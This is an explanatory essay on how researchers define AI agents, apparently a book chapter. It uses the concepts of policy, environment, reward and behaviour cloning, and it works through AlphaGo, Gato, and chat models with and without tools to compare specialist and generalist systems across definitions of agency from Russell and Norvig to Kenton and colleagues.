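# Generalist and Specialist AI Agents: What Makes One Model Trained on Many Tasks an Agent

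## Policies, environments and the systems compared

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and observes the result. Some of the most famous agents were specialists. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, could play only the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

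Six years later, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022), also from DeepMind, described Gato, a single neural network that plays Atari video games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Chat models have since become able to act in a different way, through software that lets them operate web browsers and write and run programs. Which of these systems are agents, and by what criteria? What do people gain or lose when one model replaces many specialists? The terms used to discuss both questions come mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error.

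### The loop

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 home console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball that knocks bricks out of a wall at the top. The player loses one of five lives whenever the ball gets past the paddle. *IxDRL* (2023), a paper on explaining the behaviour of trained game players, uses a version in which a program chooses among four actions: do nothing, press the fire button, move right or move left. The program receives a picture of the screen and picks an action, such as "move left". The game then moves the paddle and the ball and sends back a new picture, and the program picks again.

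The system receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a new observation in a loop. The environment is what the system acts on and observes, here the game. The policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed to its next action. This rule is now usually a neural network, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Part 1* of its introduction to reinforcement learning, OpenAI notes that people often say "policy" when they mean "agent", because the policy is in effect the agent's brain.

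*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects learning programs to Atari games. The software sends each program a screen image 160 pixels wide and 210 high and accepts 18 joystick inputs (three positions along each of two axes, with or without the button). In the paper's learning experiments, the programs chose an action every fifth frame, or twelve times a second.

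A single screen leaves something out, though. It shows where the ball is and gives no hint of which way it is travelling, which is presumably why the Breakout player in *IxDRL* receives four consecutive frames at a time. The usual terms here are "state", for a complete description of the world, and "observation", for the possibly partial view that the agent gets. Because one observation may not be enough, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions so far:

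π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

This is the probability that the policy picks action a at time t, given the history h and the task g. A policy that serves many tasks needs g, or some other way to identify its task, but a policy that only plays Breakout doesn't, because it has only one task.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats whatever an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. The boundary can also depend on one's purpose. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel, or choices of destination, and an exercise in the chapter is to decide whether any of these levels is the right one. Where one draws the boundary seems to matter little in Breakout. It matters much more for a language model inside a layer of software, since one can count that software as part of the agent or as part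 of the environment.

### Reward, return and two ways of training

Breakout keeps score, and the score supplies the reward, a number that arrives after each action and marks how well things are going. Bellemare and colleagues typically took the reward to be the change in score from one frame to the next. The return is what the rewards add up to over one complete play, τ:

R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

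Some tasks have no natural end, so the sum of rewards could grow without limit. The standard remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less.

Two plays by the same policy can go differently, because the policy may choose partly at random and the environment may respond partly at random. What one wants to compare is therefore the expected return, the average over all possible plays, with each play weighted by its probability under the policy:

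J(π) = E[R(τ)] = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

Suppose every brick is worth one point, and a certain policy breaks 30 bricks in half of its plays and 10 in the other half. Its expected return is ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20. The probability of a play is itself a product:

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and the product runs over the steps of the play. The formula uses the state s as the policy's input, a common shorthand, although the policy may see only observations. Training can change only the π factors, since the game determines how the ball bounces.

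Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. The policy acts and receives rewards, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward defines the task literally. In Atari Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that a player that did nothing outscored all their learning programs, because it lost no points by refusing to play. Maximising the reward was different from playing tennis, so inferring a system's goal from its reward can be misleading.

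Behaviour cloning trains a network on recordings of an expert, human or machine, to predict the expert's action at each moment. It uses neither a reward nor trial and error. In symbols, training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the recorded steps. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with RL. RL works directly on the outcome of the game, but somebody has to design the reward and generate a great deal of new play, which gets expensive across many games. Recordings of people can include purposeful behaviour that trial and error reaches only slowly when rewards are rare, but the cloned policy inherits the unevenness of the people it copies. The methods also differ in what they maximise, which matters for arguments about goals. A cloned Breakout policy may press "left" at exactly the moment an RL policy would,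 but its training objective contains no term for whether the ball came back.

### Language models, chat models and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This training closely resembles behaviour cloning, with the writers of the text as the expert. Zhu observes that internet text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to continue such text may pick up something about what people do in a given situation and what happens next. Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and by RL. A chat model is a language model trained further in this way to answer in conversation.

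A chat model has an environment under the formal definition. The first example of an agent in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024) is a system that exchanges messages with somebody. Each message it sends is an action, and each reply is an observation. If the system is helping a person replace a light bulb and asks for the wattage, the environment will probably return a common wattage. Because a chat model and a Breakout player both fit this loop of actions and observations, anyone who thinks that only one of them is an agent has to name a further condition.

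A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, turns its output into actions and keeps its memory. When the model writes a request to open a web page, the harness opens the page and gives the model its contents for the next step. A language agent is the model and its harness together. Under the textbook principle that anything an agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, one could equally treat the harness as part of the environment and the model alone as the agent. Some disagreements about whether language models are agents may arise because people draw this boundary in different places.

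### What "general" can mean

Researchers describe learning algorithms, trained weights and interfaces as "general", but evidence that one of these is general is not evidence that the others are.

A general algorithm is a training procedure that works on many tasks, starting afresh on each. DreamerV3, an RL method that Luo and colleagues cite, handles more than 150 tasks with a single training configuration and produces separate models and policies for them. The 2012 Atari paper, whose full title includes the phrase "general agents", measured this kind of generality. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their learning methods on five games and then ran them on 50 others, training separately on each game for 5,000 plays and then evaluating for 500. Their learning programs beat simple baselines, such as choosing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games. Van Roy similarly describes RL agents as designed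 for a broad class of environments and specialising as they gain experience of the one they are in.

In the related-work section of the Gato paper, Reed and colleagues distinguish between using one network architecture for many tasks and using one network with the same weights for all of them. They note that researchers much more often reuse the architecture and training settings but train different weights for each task, as in the leading RL methods for board games. Earlier systems had performed well on several tasks within a single domain, such as a set of Atari games. Reed and colleagues claim that Gato uses one set of weights across quite different domains. The term "generalist agent" is useful in this sense, for a single policy with one set of weights that acts in many different environments. A specialist agent is a policy whose weights come from training on one task or one narrow family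 of tasks.

Zhu writes the aim of the generalist as an average of expected returns over environments e and tasks g:

maximise over π: E over (e, g) of E[Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ)]

In the 2012 experiments, the best learning program scored 44 in Boxing and 6,459 in the game H.E.R.O., so a plain average of points would mostly reflect the H.E.R.O. score. Researchers therefore often rescale scores before averaging them. Reed and colleagues use an expert score, on which a random policy gets 0% and the task's own specialist gets 100%. The average also depends on which tasks are included, and a high average on the training tasks doesn't show how well the policy would do on a new game. Luo and colleagues treat performance on new games as an additional test.

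Cradle, another system in their survey, has a general interface: it takes in screenshots and acts through keyboard and mouse in any game or application. A shared interface makes systems easier to build and compare, but it carries over less skill than one might expect, because two games may both involve gathering wood yet differ completely in how the wood looks and which keys collect it. Orak, a test suite of 12 games, instead gives models a structured software interface. If an interface lists the legal moves, a model doesn't have to work them out itself, as a system with only a mouse must, so success through the two kinds of interface supports different claims.

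These properties combine freely. The 2012 Atari experiments had a common interface and common algorithms, with separate training for every game. Gato has common weights, and its outputs are button presses in one task and joint torques in another. The survey sorts game-playing systems by what they reuse and by what remains to be done for each game:

| Setting | Reused across games | Work that remains for each game | Example |
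|---|---|---|---|
| Per-game training | Algorithm and settings | Training a new agent | AlphaZero (a successor of AlphaGo), DreamerV3 |
| Formal specification | A solver and a formal language for rules | Writing out the rules and a model of the game | General Game Playing, a competition for such solvers |
| Parameter sharing | Policy weights | Testing on held-out games, or fine-tuning | Gato |
| Test-time adaptation | A base model and a means of retrieval | Supplying demonstrations or rules, or exploring | REGENT, which looks up demonstrations of the new game |

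### Four test cases

Four systems make good test cases for any definition of an agent. One is a specialist trained to play Go, such as AlphaGo, which takes a board position as input and outputs a move. It combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and it learned much of its skill by playing against itself.

Gato, the generalist of the group, is a network of about 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks by behaviour cloning. These include 51 standard Atari games, a further Atari set containing Breakout, and block stacking with simulated and real robot arms. Gato never trained on Go, so comparing it with AlphaGo cannot show whether learning many tasks made it weaker than a specialist. A fair comparison needs tasks that both Gato and a specialist learned. The Atari games meet this requirement because Gato learned them from recordings of specialist agents.

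The last two systems are a chat model that only converses and the same model in a harness with tools, such as a browser, a file system and a command line. The chat model without tools reads what a person types and writes an answer, and the person takes any action beyond the conversation. Both systems have the same weights. If only the version with tools is an agent, then being an agent cannot be a property of the weights alone.

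Van Roy points out that however complicated an agent's software is, the environment interacts with it only as a policy, which maps a history to probabilities over actions. AlphaGo's search procedure and a language agent's harness are both part of such a policy, because both help turn observations into actions. Anyone who accepts AlphaGo, including its search, as an agent therefore needs a reason other than the harness to deny that a language agent is one.

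Whether a system is an agent and whether it is general are separate questions in all four cases. AlphaGo clearly fits the loop of observation, action and reward, but it is extremely narrow. The chat model without tools can discuss nearly any subject, but whether it acts in any interesting sense is open to dispute. The title *A Generalist Agent* makes both claims about Gato. Gato learned 604 tasks with one set of weights, which is evidence that it is a generalist. Whether it is also an agent depends on what counts as one.

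## Definitions of an agent

Researchers disagreed about the word "agent" long before chat models existed. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in a survey of the field that it might become a "noise term" and confuse researchers. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks something like this has happened. Bent describes two recent papers on "agents" from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models that work together on medical decisions. In the other, they are systems that learned games such as hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning.

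Nearly every definition of an agent starts with a loop in which a system observes and acts. People disagree about what else the system needs, and each extra condition excludes some system that others call an agent.

### Perceiving, acting and having an agenda

The best-known definition of an agent, and one of the loosest, comes from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists it first among seven definitions from computer science. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and acts on the heating. AlphaGo, Gato and chat models, with or without tools, also qualify. This breadth is useful in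 a textbook that describes many kinds of program with one vocabulary, but it means the definition can't settle arguments about which language models are agents.

Russell and Norvig's textbook gives both a very loose description of an agent and a fairly demanding one. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) summarises the more demanding one as saying that agents differ from mere programs because they operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist for a long time, adapt to change and take on goals.

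Benthall and Clark argue that many chatbots already meet the classic definition. Users mark answers with "like" and "unlike" buttons, and developers use such judgements as rewards in RL, which gradually trains the chatbot to please its users. But this argument seems to assume too quickly that the chatbot pursues what training rewards. Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that an RL agent may not adopt its reward as its goal.

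Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion, which Bent summarises, an agent is autonomous, interacts with other agents, responds to its environment in good time, and is proactive, taking the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A chat model without tools does nothing until somebody writes to it, but this alone doesn't make it fail the proactiveness condition. AlphaGo also does nothing that affects the board during its opponent's turn, and few people think this disqualifies it. If the chat model fails, it must be because it doesn't steer the conversation towards a goal when it responds.

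To separate agents from ordinary software, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A currency converter doesn't normally meet the last condition, because its answer doesn't change the next amount that somebody types. AlphaGo meets it because its moves change the positions it will face, and a chat model meets it because its answers affect the messages that come back.

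"Its own agenda" is harder to apply. AlphaGo's developers chose Go and the goal of winning, so whether AlphaGo qualifies depends on whether an agenda must be self-chosen or need only guide the system's behaviour. Wooldridge's 1999 definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also quote, avoids this difficulty by saying that agents act autonomously to meet their "design objectives". This seems better for artificial systems, because people set the objectives of nearly all of them.

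### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system counts as having goals when the intentional stance is useful for explaining or predicting it. People who take this stance treat the system as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would make sense for it to do. They can also predict a system from the physical stance, by working from its physical make-up, or from the design stance, by assuming that it will do what its maker built it to do.

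The intentional stance is clearly useful for AlphaGo. Nobody could predict its moves by reading millions of network weights, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win has a good idea of what it will do. If its opponent threatens to capture a large group of stones, it will probably defend the group or take something more valuable elsewhere. Hardly anyone needs the intentional stance for a rock rolling down a hill, because physics is enough to predict its path.

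Ward builds a graded definition on this idea. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of mental states such as beliefs and goals, or to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards the two statements as essentially equivalent, but AlphaGo seems to meet the first much better than the second. Describing it as trying to win is extremely useful, yet it can pursue that goal in only one environment. Ward compares RL systems that adapt well in narrow settings such as chess or Go with language models that are relatively general but may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Robustness and breadth are different properties, so under a definition that combines them, specialists count as less agentic partly because they are narrow.

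A list of separate conditions makes it easier to see where a system falls short. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw one largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. A system has agency if

- it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings;
- it is the source of its own actions;
- it has a goal, or some other norm, that regulates its dealings with the environment;
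- it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

The division into four conditions is Abel's, since Barandiaran and his colleagues treat the goal and the adaptation as one. A wall collapsing under a wrecking ball shows why the second condition is needed. The wall can be described as "falling over", but the energy came from the ball and its operator. On this account agency is all or nothing, so a system that lacks any one condition isn't an agent.

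### Degrees and minimum requirements

Much of the recent literature treats agency as a matter of degree. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four properties that make an algorithmic system more agentic, especially in combination. These are the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world without a human in between (directness of impact), acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time or predicts far ahead (long-term planning).

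A system can have some of these properties without having others. AlphaGo scores high on goal-directedness and planning, but a person placed its stones on the board in the match against Lee Sedol. Its impact on the game was presumably still direct, because that person exercised no judgement. A chat model's impact is much less direct when someone reads its advice and decides whether to follow it.

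Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. Some of the grades are odd. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model without tools, gets a higher grade than AlphaGo on everything except autonomy. It does better on efficacy because AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while a chatbot can influence what people think and do. It also gets 3 for goal complexity, against AlphaGo's 2, because they judge that it responds sensibly to many complicated requests. But that seems to measure how complicated the users' goals are, and a tool such as a dictionary can help with complicated projects without having complicated goals itself.

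Grades alone don't say where agency begins, so Bent sets a threshold with three minimum requirements:

- **Environmental impact.** The system must alter its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It must pursue objectives through planning and action in several steps, and its goals should adapt to the environment instead of being "fixed optimization targets".
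- **State awareness.** It must keep and update some representation of its environment, and this must persist between interactions.

Systems that pass can score higher or lower on five dimensions, including autonomy and learning. Bent judges that simple chatbots fail and that language models with tools are an edge case, because whether they pass depends on how their builders set up the tools and memory.

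### What organisations call an agent

Companies' definitions of an agent tend to reflect what the companies build. In 2023, a group at OpenAI led by Yonadav Shavit proposed a scale of "agenticness". A system ranks higher on it the better it can reach complicated goals in complicated surroundings, adapting as it goes and needing little direct supervision. This could include a robot or a game-playing system. Anthropic's 2024 definition, which Bent quotes, is narrower. It defines agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, and keep control over how they accomplish a task. The software company LangChain similarly requires a language model that decides the control flow of an application. AlphaGo meets neither of these two definitions because it contains no language model. Both describe a kind of product and should not be read as theories of agency.

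Benthall and Clark propose that "agentic AI" now refers in practice to a way of delivering software that takes several connected steps within a business. By their definition, an autonomous robot that explores the deep sea and collects unknown creatures isn't agentic AI.

*What agentic AI is and does*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), introduces a report that bases its discussion of agents on the OECD's existing, broader definition of an AI system. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A chatbot already fits this definition, so further characteristics distinguish agents, such as their level of autonomy and degree of adaptiveness.

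The most specific criteria come from the AI Agent Index, a public database of deployed systems. Its first edition, described in *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), adopted the four properties of Chan and colleagues and included 67 systems. It excluded language models themselves, as well as any system without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web and summarise what it found.

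The latest edition covers 30 systems as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, again decline to define "agent", but they changed the criteria. A system must now show all four of the following:

- **Autonomy.** It can do most of a task by itself, although it may rely on a person for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It can work from a high-level objective and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
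- **Environmental interaction.** It has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- **Generality.** It can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the project's explanatory page, defines an AI agent by the same four characteristics. Of the Index's 30 entries, 12 are chat applications with tools (such as Claude Code), 5 are browser agents, and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks.

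Generality wasn't among the four properties that Casper and colleagues used. If generality is required, a perfect Go player isn't an agent, however well it plans, and the phrase "generalist agent" is nearly redundant. Staufer and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this requirement, since they use a separate rule to exclude "domain-specific agents", such as tools that only write code, and still call them agents. They use that rule to focus on the systems with the broadest impact, which is sensible for a database but doesn't show that a specialist isn't an agent. They also note that they use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand, without attributing human-like intentions to anything.

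### The criteria applied to four systems

The table applies the main criteria to the four test cases. Verdicts marked S come from the source named in the row, and those marked I are inferences from that source's wording.

| Criterion | AlphaGo | Gato | Chat model without tools | Same model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, fuller description, as Benthall and Clark apply it | Yes (I) | Probably (I) | Yes, if trained on feedback (S) | Yes (I) |
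| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Mostly; little social ability (I) | Mostly (I) | Doubtful; little initiative (I) | Yes (I) |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, if its designers' goal counts as its own (I) | Yes, on the same condition (I) | Doubtful; no clear agenda (I) | Yes, if the user's task counts as its own (I) |
| Intentional stance, as Ward applies it | Yes, in a narrow setting (S) | Yes, task by task (I) | Partly; behaviour can be erratic (S) | More so after RL (S) |
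| Barandiaran and colleagues, as Abel and colleagues arrange them | Yes, on most readings (I) | Yes, if responding to inputs counts as adapting (I) | Depends on whether it has a goal (I) | Yes, with the harness inside the boundary (I) |
| Chan and colleagues | High on goals and planning (I) | Moderate on goals, low on planning (I) | Low on direct impact (I) | Fairly high on all four (I) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 3, 1, 2, 1 (S) | No grades | 2, 2, 3, 3 for ChatGPT-3.5 (S) | 3, 3, 4, 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (S) |
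| Staufer and colleagues, agency criteria | No; too narrow (I) | No; cannot choose tools (I) | No; it only converses (S) | Yes, for systems such as Claude Code (S) |
| Bent, minimum requirements | No on the wording; fixed goal (I) | No on the wording; fixed goals (I) | No, for simple chatbots (S) | Edge case (S) |

The sources disagree most about whether a chat model without tools is an agent, which depends mainly on whether talking counts as acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it does to some extent. They call a chatbot's environment "mediated" because the chatbot affects the outside world only through people who read what it writes. Staufer and colleagues think conversation alone isn't enough. Both positions are reasonable given their authors' concerns. Somebody worried about manipulation should count persuasion as an effect on the world, while somebody who wants to know which systems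 can delete a file has good reason to require write access. But producing only text is a weak reason to exclude the chat model, because the model inside a language agent also produces only text.

AlphaGo may well meet Bent's requirements for an agent, even though it never revises its aim of winning. Bent's rule against fixed optimisation targets seems to exclude it, along with most of the systems in RL, a field that has called its systems agents for decades. That looks like a flaw in the rule, but Bent's examples only require a system to adapt how it pursues its goal. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, which has a single cleaning objective, on the dimensions reserved for agents. Another example is a stock-control system that keeps its core goal of efficiency and changes its approach when storage fills up or an urgent order arrives. AlphaGo similarly changes its plans constantly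 in response to its opponent.

Gato raises a different problem, since behaviour cloning never rewarded it for winning a game or stacking a block. This doesn't matter from the intentional stance. If Gato copies a skilled Breakout player well enough, we can predict its behaviour about as well as the player's by assuming that both are trying to keep the ball in play. Someone who thinks a system's goals must come from its own learning history will judge Gato and the player differently.

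### Does the answer depend on a frame?

Some of these disagreements arise because people apply the same condition in different ways. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to apply each of the four conditions. Their running example is a thermostat.

An agent's actions and observations depend on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. When a thermostat controls a boiler, one can treat the thermostat alone as the agent, and its action is to close a switch. If one includes the boiler, the action is to release heat. Similarly, in an RL system, one can include all the layers of the neural network in the agent or treat the early layers as part of the environment that supplies its observations.

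Whether a thermostat is the source of its action depends on which causes one includes in the description. One could say that the thermostat turned the boiler on, or that the cold air did, or the person who set the dial. Abel and colleagues note that even the formal causal definition of an agent by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) depends on the choice of variables.

Having a goal is the most troublesome condition, because a goal can be attributed to almost anything. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. One can describe it as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and can even describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A mathematical version of this problem arises in inverse RL, which tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. If the reward is zero for every action, the expected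 return J(π) is zero for every policy π, so every policy is optimal and any behaviour is consistent with that reward function. Ruling out such trivial answers requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as adaptation. The thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but the rule it follows stays the same. Similarly, Gato adapts in the sense that its actions depend on what it has seen, but if its weights stay fixed while it plays, it doesn't learn a new policy.

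The question of whether something is an agent can still have an answer even though Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, as long as the frame is stated. Speed also depends on a reference frame. A passenger asleep on a train is stationary relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track. The analogy isn't perfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of an agent's frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

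Their argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the word "arbitrary" suggests. They claim only that two plausible choices of variables give different verdicts on the source of action in *some* cases, on adaptation in many systems, and on goals in nearly all. None of these claims implies that every frame is equally good, or that switching between two sensible frames always changes the verdict on a particular system.

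If someone opens a window, the working thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools and turns it off when the room is warm again, while the broken one keeps doing what it was doing before. Saying that the working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20° lets one predict what it will do after many kinds of disturbance. Saying that the broken one has a goal predicts only that its output is constant. This difference would remain even if one adopted a frame in which it didn't count. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that frames might be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power.

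So it seems enough to state the frame. This resolves some disputes, such as whether a language agent includes its harness, because people can each say where they draw the boundary. Other disputes only become clearer. If two people agree that a system has a goal when it keeps working towards the same outcome despite obstacles, they still need experiments on goal-directedness to find out whether a given chat model has one.

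### The case against language agents

Language models with tools do well on most of the criteria in the table, but Perrier and Bennett (2025) think this is misleading. They argue that before asking whether something plans or pursues goals, one has to be able to pick it out and recognise it again later. They give four conditions for this. An agent must be identifiable, so that an observer can tell it from its environment and from other agents. It must also have continuity during a session, persistence between sessions, and consistency in its description and actions.

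They argue that language models make all four hard to satisfy, for four reasons. A language model is stateless, so it keeps no record of a conversation unless somebody feeds the earlier text back in. It is stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different or contradictory answers. It is sensitive to wording, so a trivial rephrasing can change what it does. Finally, it deals with everything through language, receiving a description of a web page or a room in tokens and returning more tokens. This may lose information and leaves the model open to manipulation by misleading text.

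A harness helps only partly, in their view. Adding a memory gives the model more text to read without changing the model, and the model may still contradict what it reads. Memory can also make it harder to tell agents apart. If two assistants use the same language model with different but overlapping memory stores, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. Tools at least leave a record of actions that people can check, but the model still chooses its tools by generating text, with the same randomness and sensitivity to wording.

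Not all of these weaknesses count against agency. AlphaGo's neural networks don't remember past games either. They compute their outputs from the position that the rest of the program gives them, and most people are willing to call the whole program an agent. RL policies may choose actions partly at random too, but a system that reaches the same goal by a different route each time is still pursuing that goal. It would count against agency if the system's goal varied at random, or if a stray phrase made it abandon one goal for another.

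Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that people and corporations change too. They answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, and that a corporation persists because stable legal practices maintain it. But the corporation example seems to support the reply. If outside records and rules can give a corporation a lasting identity, a harness with a reliable log and memory might do the same for a language agent. The remaining question is how reliable the log and memory are. Perrier and Bennett concede that how these weaknesses affect agency is largely an empirical matter, and they recommend measuring the effect before, during and after deployment. That recommendation is easier to accept than their claim that language agents struggle to meet *whichever* criterion of agency one chooses, since language agents easily meet Russell and Norvig's short definition.

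The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a language model trained to predict text is best thought of as a simulator rather than an agent. The model can produce the words of a general, a nurse or a swindler, and each of these characters may pursue goals, but the model itself has none, just as the laws of physics have no goals even though they govern people who do. On this view, it is a category mistake to ask about the model's goals instead of those of the character it is currently producing.

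In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds take a related view. They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can use words like "believes" and "wants" without taking them literally. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally settled on one, but a chatbot may not have. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer from the same point, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. So the chatbot may be playing a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than a single character with a definite state of mind.

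The role-play view is persuasive about sincerity and inner states, but it is weaker as an argument that nothing is acting. A language agent that sends an email while playing a diligent assistant has still sent a real email. The intentional stance depends on whether the assistant character is stable enough to predict, and a character that appears in nearly every conversation may be. The simulator view also fits a model trained only on prediction better than it fits a current chat model. Ward notes that the usual RL fine-tuning arguably makes a language model's behaviour more coherently goal-directed. After such training, the model no longer simply continues a text as its likely author would.

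### The case for minimal agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that RL can make an artificial system an agent, at least in a minimal sense. He assumes that agency takes several forms, and that the most basic form requires much less than human deliberation. It consists roughly in pursuing goals by interacting with an environment. RL favours outputs that led to better results, so what such a system does now depends on what its earlier actions achieved. This requires no consciousness, language or human-like beliefs.

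Butlin also describes a richer form. Some RL systems use a model of their environment to predict the results of different actions before choosing one, and he thinks we may reasonably call this acting for reasons. AlphaGo's search looks like a good example, since the program picks a move partly because of where it would lead.

The account explains why a thermostat seems at most a borderline case. A thermostat responds to its environment, but no history of success and failure made it respond that way. The account also addresses the worry about arbitrary goals, because any goal ascribed to a system has to help explain how the system learned to behave as it does.

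Butlin's argument gives AlphaGo the strongest claim to agency of the four systems, even though it is the narrowest. A chat model trained with RL after learning to predict text has some claim, probably a stronger one if the RL included long tasks with tools, in which early actions affected what the model could do later. Gato gets no direct support, because it never learned from the results of its own actions, although many of the specialists it copied did. If minimal agency comes from learning what one's actions achieve, copying many agents into one network might produce a generalist that isn't an agent. However, RL may not be the only route to agency. Gato's behaviour could still be organised around goals it picked up from the players it imitated, and Butlin's argument doesn't rule that out.

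## Formal tests of agency and what generality implies

On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends partly on how it learned, so the account does not settle whether Gato is an agent. Several researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have looked for definitions precise enough to settle such cases by calculation or experiment. One group asks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Another asks whether a goal predicts the system's behaviour better than a mechanism does. A mathematical result about generality also shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that can reach many different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works.

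### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably charge something different if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if somebody fitted a wider pipe.

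Their simplest worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the expected payoffs are

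going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

The mouse should go right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if the ice changes so that the mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time. If both changes happen, they cancel out and the mouse should go right.

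The test is informative only if the mouse knows about the change. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will go right as usual, whether or not it is an agent. But if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has many trials in which to learn this, then if it still goes right, that is evidence that it is not an agent.

Two further checks help to establish what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, the experimenter makes the chance of getting the cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse's choice then stops depending on how slippery the floor is, the mouse cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. A mouse that chooses directions for the sake of cheese should then stop responding to where the cheese is. If it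 still responds, the cheese's location must be affecting its behaviour in some other way.

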